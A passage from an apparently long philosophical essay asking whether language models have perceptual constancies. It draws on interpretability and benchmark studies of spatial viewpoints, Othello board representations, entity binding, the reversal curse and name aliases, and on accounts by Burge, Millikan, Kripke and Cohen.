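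People who took a pilot version of the test got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. Taylor and Tversky's readers probably had an easier task. They read carefully ordered descriptions, studied each one for six to eight minutes on average in the first experiment, and apart from drawing the maps only had to judge statements true or false. The models' low scores are therefore poor evidence that models lack an ability people have. The scores also don't show the limit of what current systems can do, because the test left out models trained to reason at length and the strongest models of 2026.

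Other tests have found a similar weakness. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports that models do worse with directions relative to an observer than with compass directions. In their written reasoning, they sometimes give the correct heading and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. The equivalent error in Etna would be to work out that the driver is going south and then put the Town Hall on the west side of the road.

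*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) found the same contrast with descriptions of photographed rooms. Some errors seemed to come from common word associations, and the paper concludes that models rely heavily on these instead of building a coherent picture of the room. This conclusion is too strong, because a model could have a usable map in compass terms and still be bad at rotating it. That would also explain why it does well with compass directions and badly with directions that depend on the point of view.

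Training affects whether a model forms such a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small models on paths through grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like representation of the grid, while models trained to produce the shortest path kept relying on the directions in their input. Further training on random walks helped one of the shortest-path models with new cases but didn't change its basic strategy. Balthazar's example suggested that variation matters while a system is being shaped, and in these models the timing of that variation seems to matter too. Ordinary text supplies varied viewpoints, since people often mix route and survey descriptions, as Taylor and Tversky found in *Perspective in Spatial Descriptions*.

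### "Mine" and "yours" on the Othello board

We can't tell from test scores how a model stores a viewpoint. It is clearer in the network mentioned earlier, which received only lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined this network with linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations. Probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were at best about 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") were more than 99 per cent accurate. A disc that stays black is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's.

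The network hasn't lost the colours. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, which would explain why it did badly on colours while more complex probes reached 98.7 per cent.

When the researchers pushed the network's internal states towards "mine" or "yours" for one disc, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. The network evidently uses this coding of the board, which is efficient because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour each is playing.

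Using a linear probe to look only for black and white would have led researchers to underestimate how well the network tracked the board. The same could happen with Etna. Even if the route and survey descriptions led to different internal states, the model might have worked out one layout and stored it relative to two viewpoints. Viewpoint-relative coding isn't a sign that the states are only about the stimulation, since vision also represents the coin's tilt relative to the viewer. But "mine" is the researchers' label, since the network predicts both players' moves and doesn't play for either side.

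### Characters who know different things

A story can contain several points of view, and in earlier tests, models handled a character's false belief better than the user's own. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated how models keep track of what each character knows. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model must then say what Bob believes is in Carla's container. The right answer is "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does.

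The researchers worked out the following steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the drink's mark together with those of Carla and her container.
3. When a question names Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's mark, and then uses that to retrieve the word "coffee".
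4. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, a further mark makes information about her available for questions about him.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues moved the model's internal states from one story to another. In one case the correct answers to the two stories were "coffee" and "tea", but after the change the model answered "beer". The state they moved apparently meant "the first drink" rather than a particular drink. They used only stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but don't measure how often. The researchers are less certain about exactly what information the fourth step carries.

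The model stores "coffee" once, and seems to use Carla's record for Bob as well when he can see her. This looks a little like a single state of the story's world that several characters can know about. But each character in the main stories fills a different container, so Bob may not know what Carla's contains, but he never has a false belief about it. The model also ties the coffee to Carla and not just to the container, so it could be storing what Carla did instead of what the container holds.

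A better test would have Carla replace Bob's beer with coffee while he is away. Suppose an experimenter then found the model's internal state that records the actual contents and changed it from coffee to tea. If the model keeps the same state of the world when the point of view changes between characters, its answers about the container and about Carla's belief should change to "tea", while its answer about Bob's belief should remain "beer".

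The marks for "first" and "second" also depend on sentence order, so they change if the story introduces Carla before Bob, even though the containers and drinks are the same. As on the Othello board, the model can give stable answers even when the code changes.

### No position in the scene

A coin's tilt is relative to the eyes of the person looking at it, and if that person steps to one side, the ellipse on the retina changes. For models that take images, the camera's position partly substitutes for the viewer's. According to work cited in *4MT-VLM* (2026), such models reason competently from the camera's position but fail from the position of someone or something else in the scene.

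A text-only model doesn't even have a position in the scene, as a camera does. The "you" who drives through Etna is an imagined driver, and "mine" on the Othello board refers to the pieces of whichever player moves next. The model does have a place in a conversation, and "I" in its output can refer to the model itself, but that doesn't give it a position in the town or on the board.

Taylor and Tversky's readers had never been to Etna, a fictional town, but they had bodies with a left and a right side and had spent years walking round real streets, so they could imagine themselves in the driver's position. A text-only model has to learn what "left" means from how people use the word. When the driver in the text turns a corner, the model receives one more fact about the driver, whereas a person who walks round a coin receives different light because they have moved.

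## Stability when the name changes

When a cat walks behind a screen and comes out at the other end, people normally see it as the same cat. Burge's definition of constancy covers this case because it includes representing an individual thing as the same, not just its shape or size. People mentioned in a text can also drop out of view and return. A hospital report might mention "the surgeon", describe the waiting room, and then add that "she" has gone home and that "Dr Okafor" will be back on Monday. Expressions that refer to the same thing are coreferential, and a reader has to work out which expressions these are.

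A cat that goes out of sight usually looks much the same when it reappears, but a text may call the same person "the surgeon" and then "Dr Okafor". Different things can also look the same. A second, identical cat might appear, and a hospital might employ two Dr Okafors. To test whether a model keeps track of a person, we therefore have to vary the name and the person independently.

### Recognising a thing again

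Millikan holds that people perceive the world through language, and she builds her account of concepts on this kind of ability. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, she says that having a concept of something, such as a dog called Fido, involves a practical and fallible ability to tell when incoming information is about that thing again. Someone may recognise Fido by his face, his bark or the sound of his name, and none of these is more essential to the concept than the others. Millikan (2000) points out in *Substance Concepts Through Language* that people also have many concepts of things they know only from hearing about them. So a text-only model wouldn't lack a concept of Fido merely because it had never met him. But she says only that a concept involves this ability, so a model might have the ability and still lack the concept.

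On this account, concepts can go wrong in two ways. A concept is equivocal if it mixes up two things, such as two dogs called Fido. Two concepts are redundant if someone has both for the same dog without realising it.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for both errors in five older models in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025). They recorded the models' internal states at mentions of people, places and organisations, and scored how well the states formed one group per thing, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when several things shared a name. For example, Llama-2-7B's states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by layer 8. The models scored 0.66 to 0.8 when one thing had several names, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. For names as different as "Saski Baskonia"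 and "Taugrés", which belong to the same basketball team, Llama-2-7B's score fell to about 0.5.

Sakata and colleagues first compressed the states with a method that uses the correct answers. Like a probe's accuracy, the scores don't show that the models use this information.

### Keeping track within one context

A model that reads about the surgeon also has to attach the right facts to her and not to someone else in the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts. One of them places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, without naming either city. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model must connect Bob with Thailand. They proposed that the model has a tag for each pair and adds it to the internal states for both members:

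state at "Bob" = vector for Bob + person tag 2

state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2

When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tags 1 and 2 by averaging over many texts, then added or subtracted it inside LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

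| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the proposal predicts. Random changes had almost no effect.

In longer lists, models use more than a pair's position to find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models rely on position for pairs near the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of one model's behaviour. Models also use a direct pointer to the answer and the word in the question. For example, they can use the name "Ann" to find the pie she loves.

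The questions in these experiments repeat a word from the text, so the results show how a model attaches facts to "Bob", but not how it works out that Bob is also "the surgeon". Suppose a text says that Dr Okafor is the surgeon and that the surgeon has the keys. A model asked what Dr Okafor has could answer in two steps, from "Okafor" to "surgeon" and from "surgeon" to "keys". Or it could give both expressions the same tag, which would be more like a single representation of the person. In that case, replacing the tag on "surgeon" with the one on "Okafor" should not change any answers.

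Models are good at following things through a story when the names stay the same. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked people and models where an object ended up after characters had moved it around. People were right 75.3 per cent of the time when they produced the answer themselves and 79.3 per cent when they chose between answers, and they did worse as the number of objects and places grew. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, made almost no mistakes. Models did about as well when the objects had invented names, so they weren't just guessing where such objects usually belong. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story, while a model has the whole text in its context when it answers.

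Such accuracy doesn't require a running record of where everything is. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, moves them and takes them out. They examined CodeLlama-13B's internal state just before it had to say what one of the boxes contained. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were less than 30 per cent accurate, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts when it reaches the question, instead of updating a record of all the boxes as it reads.

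They also found that when someone removes the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag that makes it less likely to output "jar" whichever box the question is about. If Box 1 also held a jar, the model could leave that one out of its answers too. It would then have an equivocal concept in Millikan's sense, because it would be treating two jars as one.

A person watching a cat sees it as the same cat before anyone asks about it. A language model can put off recognizing that an object is the same until a question requires it, because the earlier text is still available. Correct answers about an object are therefore weak evidence that the model has a lasting internal representation of it.

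### Facts learned in one direction

A model can't look back at its training text, so it has to rely on whatever links between names and facts its weights contain. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that these links may work in only one direction. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

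Someone reasoning about the people themselves would not have this difficulty. By Bayes' rule,

P(Daphne | director) = P(director | Daphne) × P(Daphne) / P(director)

If one of 1,000 celebrities directed the film, learning that it was Daphne makes P(director | Daphne) equal to 1. By Bayes' rule, P(Daphne | director) is then 1 × 0.001 / 0.001, which is also 1. Next-token training doesn't link the two probabilities in this way. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence that starts with the name directly trains a model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

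Other kinds of training help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact in the reversed text. These models also did much better on reversal tasks.

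Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether a model that passes such tests has a single record of each fact. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the test facts in the forward direction only. With ordinary next-token training, the models almost never answered the reversed questions correctly. Two methods that hide words during training did better, although the columns are only roughly comparable because the models differed:

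| Test facts | Model that fills in hidden words | Next-token model that also receives copies with hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

All of these figures fell to zero when training never hid the name that a reversed question asks for.

Even after the improvement, the models' internal state for a fact stayed far from the state for its reverse, and a probe could not reliably distinguish the step between them from the step to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two separate entries, though they tested only for linear links and acknowledge that a more complicated one could exist. The two entries could also be about one person, just as a library catalogue can list one book under both its author and its title.

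*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that a next-token model must see a fact in reverse to answer the reversed question. Ma, Huang and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which give no information about anyone's marriage, to the training data. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

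Ma and colleagues also prove that a very small network can learn the reverse in this way. Their proof relies on a tendency of training to favour weights with little independent structure. In a simplified version with one couple, each number shows how strongly a name in the input favours a name in the output:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

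"Alice's husband is Bob" requires the 1 at the bottom left, and the sentences about names require the other two. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on x, which no sentence determines. The proof measures structure by the sum of the table's singular values, which for x between 0 and 1 is

√(x² − 2x + 5)

The sum falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so training favours filling in the reversed fact. Without the sentences about names, the sum is smallest at x = 0, and the network never learns who Bob's wife is.

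The proof assumes that the network already treats "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so although it shows that next-token training doesn't make the reversal curse inevitable, ordinary models may still have it. The extra sentences also require the model to predict "Alice", which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that reversal fails when training never requires such a prediction.

### Facts learned under one name

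Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, none of them a leading system of 2026, by asking the same factual questions and changing only the name of the person or thing. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but it called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. It also gave the right sport for the footballer Pepillo II, but the wrong one when the question used his full name, José García Castro. Across the models, answers were fairly stable when only the spelling changed, and less stable with alternative names and abbreviations such as "NYT".

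A model can apparently still use some of what it learned about a thing under one name when a question uses another. Nishida and colleagues counted how often public training text mentioned each thing under each of its names. When questions used an alternative name, Pythia-12B's accuracy was related to how often the text mentioned the thing under any name, even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question (a partial correlation of 0.15). Accuracy was less strongly related to the frequency of that particular name (0.06). Both correlations are small.

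A model may match two names for the same thing without having the same facts available under both. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models often matched names across languages for more than 95 per cent of facts, but gave consistent answers at much lower rates, such as 64 and 60 per cent.

### Why the two cases differ

If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the context, attention can connect it with a question about the film's director, because both are available at once. During training, sentences about David Guetta and sentences about Jack Back usually change a model's weights at different times, and the model may never receive a text that mentions both names.

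In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary next-token networks on facts in which each person was a single unit with its own vector, instead of a name made of several tokens. The networks learned to reverse facts they had been trained on in only one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. They again had difficulty reversing facts when each person had a two-token name.

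Wang and Sun suggest that a network represents a person one way in its lower layers, where it reads the name, and another way in its upper layers, where it predicts the name. They also suggest that learning about one person interferes with what the network has learned about others with similar names. Millikan's account of concepts requires the ability to work out which signs belong to one person. Wang and Sun's successful networks never had to do this, because the researchers had already done it by giving each person one unit.

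A model may therefore represent Dr Okafor as one object when it reads a hospital report, but not represent David Guetta as one object in its weights. The model can combine everything in the report about Okafor when a question requires it, while what it learned about Guetta may remain in several records that are only partly connected.

### Hesperus and Phosphorus

People also keep separate records of one thing under different names. Venus was once called Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning. An observer who knows both names might believe that Hesperus is visible tonight and deny that Phosphorus is. This isn't irrational, because the names alone don't show that they refer to one planet. Frege used the same example with the names "the morning star" and "the evening star".

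An observer who doesn't realize that the morning star and the evening star are the same object is still thinking about Venus in both cases. Similarly, when Pythia-12B calls David Guetta a DJ and Jack Back, his alias, an actor, it may have two concepts of the same man, so the mismatch doesn't show that it represents nobody. Someone who sees a cat go behind a screen and thinks a second cat has come out has lost track of the cat, but saw it both times.

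The reversal curse fits this comparison less well because the observer had never learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models had trained on sentences saying who directed the film. Still, people can fail to retrieve something they have learned. Language students can often translate a foreign word into their own language but not the other way round, and we still think they have some idea what the word means.

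The puzzle removes an objection but isn't positive evidence. We credit the observer with thoughts about Venus partly because they can find Hesperus again the next evening and correct their mistakes about it. A model that repeats facts about Guetta when given his usual name might only have learned which words go with that name. Distinguishing the two Georgias is better evidence, because the model can't do it from the name alone.

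### How a name might reach its bearer

Philosophers disagree about what connects a name to its bearer. John Searle thought that a name's meaning is roughly a set of descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander" for Aristotle. Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about whoever did invent it. Kripke thought such a speaker refers to Einstein because each speaker took the name from an earlier one, in a chain of communication that leads back to Einstein.

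*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses Steffen Koch's argument that language models inherit the reference of names from the writers of their training text, because they learn to use words as those writers did. If Koch is right, "Jack Back" in a model's output refers to David Guetta even when the model calls him an actor.

The article rejects Koch's argument on the ground that training uses posts only as data about sequences of words. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the books' meaning doesn't matter. It proposes instead that a model's names refer because its designers intended it to give true answers. In the same way, a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" can refer to a particular customer even when nobody at the bank has him in mind.

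The comparison with counting is unconvincing because a count of "and" discards everything the books say about Kant, while training on them preserves a good deal about which facts go with his name. Inferring from the training objective that a model deals only in word sequences is also an example of the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

A better reason to doubt Koch's view is that, in Kripke's account, speakers intend to use a name for the same person as those they heard it from, and a model may have no intentions. But the article concedes that people rarely form this intention explicitly, so it isn't clear how much a speaker needs to join the chain.

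Even if models do join these chains, that would determine only what their words refer to. Separate chains would link "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" to the same man, even in a model whose internal states for the two names had nothing in common.

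## Whether stability across texts is constancy

Some models do hold things stable, such as the discs on an Othello board. The simplest argument from such results to constancy has three lines:

1. A constancy is a capacity to represent something as the same while the proximal stimulation varies.
2. Language models represent things as the same while the tokens vary.
3. So language models have constancies.

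The reasoning is valid, but the experiments don't establish line 2. They show that models give the same answers, or enter similar internal states, when the tokens vary. The dispute is about whether those states represent anything.

One could remove "represent" from both lines and define a constancy as just a capacity to respond in the same way to one distant thing while the stimulation varies. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, define a constancy mechanism in roughly this way. Line 2 is then much easier to defend. But a system with constancies in this weaker sense might not represent anything, and Adams and Maher think this is true even of animals. The argument therefore has to use the same definition throughout.

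### Seeing the shadow as well as the cup

Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, argues that the standard definitions don't give a clear and substantive account of constancy, and that the dispute about Burge's threshold can't be settled without one. Schulte builds a general account from paradigm examples. This is harder for text, because there are no agreed examples of textual constancy to start from. The familiar examples all involve a sense organ. Constancy might require one, or the examples might only reflect which cases psychologists have studied.

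In *Perceptual Constancy*, Cohen objects to the textbook definition of constancy as simply a stable perceptual response under varying conditions. A plain coffee cup partly in shadow looks the same colour all over, but people can also see where the shadow ends, which they couldn't do if they responded to both parts in exactly the same way. Cohen concludes that perception represents what changes as well as what stays the same, and that there is no general account of which combinations of the two count as constancy.

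Cohen cites a 1986 experiment by Arend and Reeves in which people adjusted a coloured patch under one light to match a patch under another. They made large adjustments when told to match hue and saturation, and very small ones when told to make the patch look as if it came from the same piece of paper as the other. People had both kinds of information available, and the instruction determined which they used.

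An experimenter could run a similar test with a hospital record, "The patient died at 04:10", and a message, "Grandad went just after four." The experimenter would ask the model whether both texts refer to the same death and which one a relative wrote. A model that recognised the death only by losing the difference in wording would fail the second question.

There is some reason to expect models to keep wording and register (the level of formality) as well as content. Next-token prediction rewards this, because a French sentence usually continues in French and a formal letter usually stays formal. The original tokens also remain in the context. But having the wording available doesn't show that a model separates it from the content, the way people see the shadow as separate from the cup's colour. Interventions on the model's internal state could test this. If the model does separate them,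 changing the part of the state that carries formality should change the style of its output but not its answer about when the patient died. Benchmarks that compare only a model's answers to paraphrases can't test for this separation.

### Discounting and comparing

On the traditional view, the visual system achieves constancy by estimating distance, angle or lighting and discounting it. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, rejects this view, arguing that it focuses too much on vision and cannot explain how constancy guides action. She proposes that constancy is a capacity to track relations that stay the same, either among things in the scene or between a thing and the perceiver. Changes in stimulation over time reveal these relations, and perceivers can sometimes produce those changes by moving.

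Cohen describes models of colour vision that also work without a separate description of the surface. They compare two signals and work out whether a change in lighting could explain the difference. Such a system can't discard its estimate of the lighting, because the comparison depends on it.

Text allows both methods. Suppose that the police usually report half the true size of a demonstration, and the organisers usually report twice the true size:

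| Police figure | Organisers' figure | Size implied by the police figure | Size implied by the organisers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |

A reader who corrects each figure for its source gets 1,000 both times in the first row. A reader who compares the two figures only has to notice that the organisers' figure is four times the police figure, as it should be if both describe the same crowd, and doesn't need to work out the crowd's size. Both methods require the reader to remember who supplied each number, and either lets the reader see that the matching figures in the second row are a sign of disagreement.

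Buccella's account only partly fits a text-only model. A text can describe relations among things, such as the position of Etna's school relative to its park, but the model has no position of its own in the town. Still, if Buccella is right, a model does not lack constancy just because its internal states record relations and not viewpoint-free properties.

### Things that didn't cause the text

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge also holds that a perceptual state refers to a particular thing only if the right sort of causal relation connects them and the thing has at least one of the properties the state attributes to it. If someone hallucinates a red ball, their perceptual state purports to refer to something but refers to nothing.

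Charles Darwin helped cause the texts about him, but Sherlock Holmes didn't cause any of the stories about him. A model might still give equally stable answers about both, whether a question uses a name or a description such as "Watson's friend". If the same processing produces the stability in both cases, the stability doesn't show that the model's state refers to something that caused that state.

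Fiction is harder to treat as a special case for most language models than pictures are for human vision. A defender of the constancy argument could point out that a painted figure far down a painted road can look as tall as one in the foreground, and nobody concludes that size constancy is never about real people. But human vision evolved among real objects long before there were paintings, so pictures can be treated as a special case that leaves its normal function unaffected. Most language models had novels in their training text from the beginning.

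Tomorrow's heavy rain can't have caused today's forecast of it, but an approaching area of low pressure may cause both. Under Burge's requirement, the forecast could at best put a reader in perceptual contact with today's low pressure, not with tomorrow's rain. Yet a model's answers would be about the rain, whether the text said "heavy rain tomorrow" or "tomorrow will be very wet".

Texts about abstract topics may have no suitable distal cause. "65,537 is prime" and "2¹⁶ + 1 is prime" state the same fact, and a model that treated them alike would have recognised one number under two descriptions. That resembles constancy, but the number presumably didn't cause either sentence.

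Models may still be able to *think* about these things. Burge distinguishes representation that depends on a direct link to a thing, as in "that red sphere", from representation that relies entirely on concepts. The encyclopedia's example of the second kind is "the shortest spy in all the world in 2019", which someone can understand without having encountered the spy. Burge also allows that people can acquire a concept, such as water, through communication with others. The missing causes therefore count only against the claim that models perceive Holmes, tomorrow's rain or prime numbers. But if a model handles texts about bridges in the same way as texts about primes, we may not need perception to explain its stability across texts about bridges either.

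### Content that someone has already formed

In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Graham uses the same prime number to explain Burge's account of what he calls interlocution, learning from what others say. Sally knows by mathematical reasoning that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who believes her. On Burge's account in "Content Preservation" (1993), Rick can then know it too, although he hasn't seen a proof. His knowledge depends on Sally's reasons, much as the conclusion of a long argument depends on earlier steps preserved in memory.

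On this account, people perceive words but understand contents. Perceptual states get their contents partly from lawlike causal relations to physical things, whereas the relation between words and their subject matter, as Burge puts it, "involves a mind". Sally has already formed the thought that the number is prime, so Rick only has to understand it. The visual system, by contrast, has to derive a person's height from stimulation that doesn't yet mean anything.

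Burge at first concluded that the belief that someone has said something can be warranted without support from sense experience. On this view, perceiving the words only triggers the understanding. To support this, he imagined creatures whose assertions reach each other's brains by a reliable physical route that bypasses eyes and ears. A text-only model is more like these creatures than like people, because it receives tokens without seeing or hearing them.

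The philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren objected that perception can support a belief about something one doesn't perceive. For example, someone who sees a light on in a professor's office may have good reason to believe that the professor is in. So perception may support people's beliefs about contents even though they perceive words and not contents. Graham replied that Burge never relied on the general principle Malmgren attacked.

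Burge later abandoned his conclusion for a different reason. People can't reliably understand what others say unless they reliably perceive the words, so perception is part of the competence and contributes to the warrant. He now calls this warrant empirical, but "barely empirical". The imagined creatures show only that other minds might understand others without perception.

Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is a sign of truth because presenting the truth is one of reason's functions. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, replies that something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, camouflage has the function of hiding an animal from predators, even if predators eat most of the animals that have it.

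These objections concern why we are entitled to believe what we are told. They don't remove the distinction between perceiving words and understanding their contents, which Burge still accepts. If that distinction applies to models, it weakens the argument for constancy. Two retinal images of a person have no contents to compare until the visual system processes them, but "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is shut" already mean the same thing in English. A model that treats the two sentences alike may only be preserving that shared meaning.

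Texts also pass on the results of their authors' own constancies. If two witnesses see a man from 5 m and 10 m away, both may write that he was about 1.8 m tall. Their visual systems have already corrected for distance, and the model receives the same height twice. The model would have to make the correction itself if the witnesses had written that the man filled 20.4 degrees of their view from 5 m and 10.3 degrees from 10 m:

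height = 2 × distance × tan(angle / 2)

This gives 1.8 m in both cases. People hardly ever write such reports, and a model that answered correctly might just be doing trigonometry. That wouldn't necessarily rule out constancy. Cohen reports that familiarity with objects such as fruit improves people's colour constancy, so human constancy isn't purely perceptual. But Burge denies that constancies depend on reasoning, and working through a formula looks very much like reasoning.

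A system doesn't automatically understand the content of the text it processes. A photocopier preserves a letter's content without understanding it. Rick understands Sally only because he knows what a prime number is. Whether a language model has any concepts of this kind is a separate question.

A listener still has work to do in "preserving" content. Burge assumes that some unconscious process leads from perceiving words to understanding them. The corresponding process in a model includes joining "ta / ble" into one word and distinguishing the two Georgias. Someone who thinks that models have constancies could say they are found in this process, but they would then be constancies for words or for what is said. Showing that a model has a constancy for bridges would require further evidence.

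It is also unclear whose content a model preserves when the text comes from a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) extends his work on interlocution to mathematical proofs that rely on a computer. A computer may print a result that nobody had thought of before. If the content must come from a mind, the natural candidates are the mathematicians and programmers whose methods the computer follows. This answer works less well for text from another language model, because its designers didn't specify the steps that lead to a particular claim. Its sentences depend partly on the people who wrote its training text, but perhaps none of them had the thought that a new sentence expresses.

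### Illusions for a reader of tokens

If models have constancies, we should expect them to have illusions too. Burge allows for what he calls brute error, which occurs when a capacity is working properly and nobody is misusing it. In an example Buccella quotes, a bump lit from above can produce the same retinal stimulation as a dent lit from below. Light usually comes from above, so a visual system that relies on this will take the dent for a bump.

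A forged document might seem to be the textual equivalent. A prankster writes a notice in the council's name saying that the bridge is closed, and a user pastes it into a conversation. The bridge is open. Whether the model makes a mistake depends on what its state is about:

| What the state is about | Its content | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The world described | The bridge is closed | No |
| The author | The council has announced a closure | No |
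| The conversation partner | The user has supplied a notice | Yes |
| What is said | The notice says that the bridge is closed | Yes |

Graham's account of comprehension supports the last row. A listener understands a speaker correctly if the speaker did present the claim as true, whether or not the claim is true. So lies and forgeries can mislead people who have understood them correctly.

The fault may lie entirely with the source. A forged notice can match a genuine one token for token, since the model doesn't receive the paper, ink or signature. If nothing else in the context reveals the forgery, the model can't detect it however it processes the tokens, and the mistake is a brute error. But if the notice says that the bridge will be closed until 31 June, the model has evidence that something is wrong, because June has only 30 days. If it doesn't use that evidence, the fault is partly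 its own.

A forgery also differs from most visual illusions, which can persist after someone explains them. A dent lit from below can still look like a bump to someone who knows it is a dent. When the user explains that the notice is a forgery, a good model should stop saying that the bridge is closed but still be able to report the notice's contents. The model was never mistaken about those contents, so the forgery seems more like ordinary deception than an illusion.

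Ambiguity is a better comparison because nobody has to lie. "The mayor said on Monday the bridge would close" may mean that the mayor spoke on Monday or that the bridge would close on Monday. Suppose the day in such sentences usually refers to when someone spoke. A model that favours this reading will usually be right, but wrong when the writer meant the closing date. If the context contained a timetable that resolved the ambiguity, the model is at fault for not using it. If it didn't, the error is brute, though the writer could have been clearer.

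An illusion should also be predictable from how the system works. Researchers could train one small model on text in which the day mentioned is usually the day of the speech, and another on text in which it is usually the day of the closure. Each model should then misinterpret ambiguous sentences that the other gets right, which would be good evidence of an illusion about what people say. An illusion about the world would require a true report that the model interprets correctly but uses wrongly, for example by combining a report from one harbour with the measurements of another.

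### Whether constancy would be enough

Adams and Maher deny that constancy mechanisms are enough for representation, even in animals. They compare these mechanisms with shivering, which has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur by mistake when there has been no drop. Burge doesn't count responses like this as representations. Adams and Maher argue that a constancy mechanism differs mainly in having the function of indicating something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter. The image on the retina is just as real as the object that causes it, so responding to the object isn't a way of telling reality from appearance.

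They also doubt that variation in the stimulation matters. A sphere, unlike a cube, has the same outline from every direction, yet it would be odd to say that people represent cubes but not spheres. This counterexample is weak because the image of a sphere still varies with distance and lighting, and the visual system can use one capacity for shape constancy on both objects.

Adams and Maher's other argument is that a system represents things in its own right only if it *can* change its behaviour in response to its inaccuracies, though it needn't always do so. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window can't shut itself, so a person has to do it. Constancy mechanisms often produce predictable errors about size, and they can't correct these errors themselves either. Burge could reply that a system can be wrong without being able to correct its mistake, so a toad may see a worm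 as larger than it is even if the toad can never find out.

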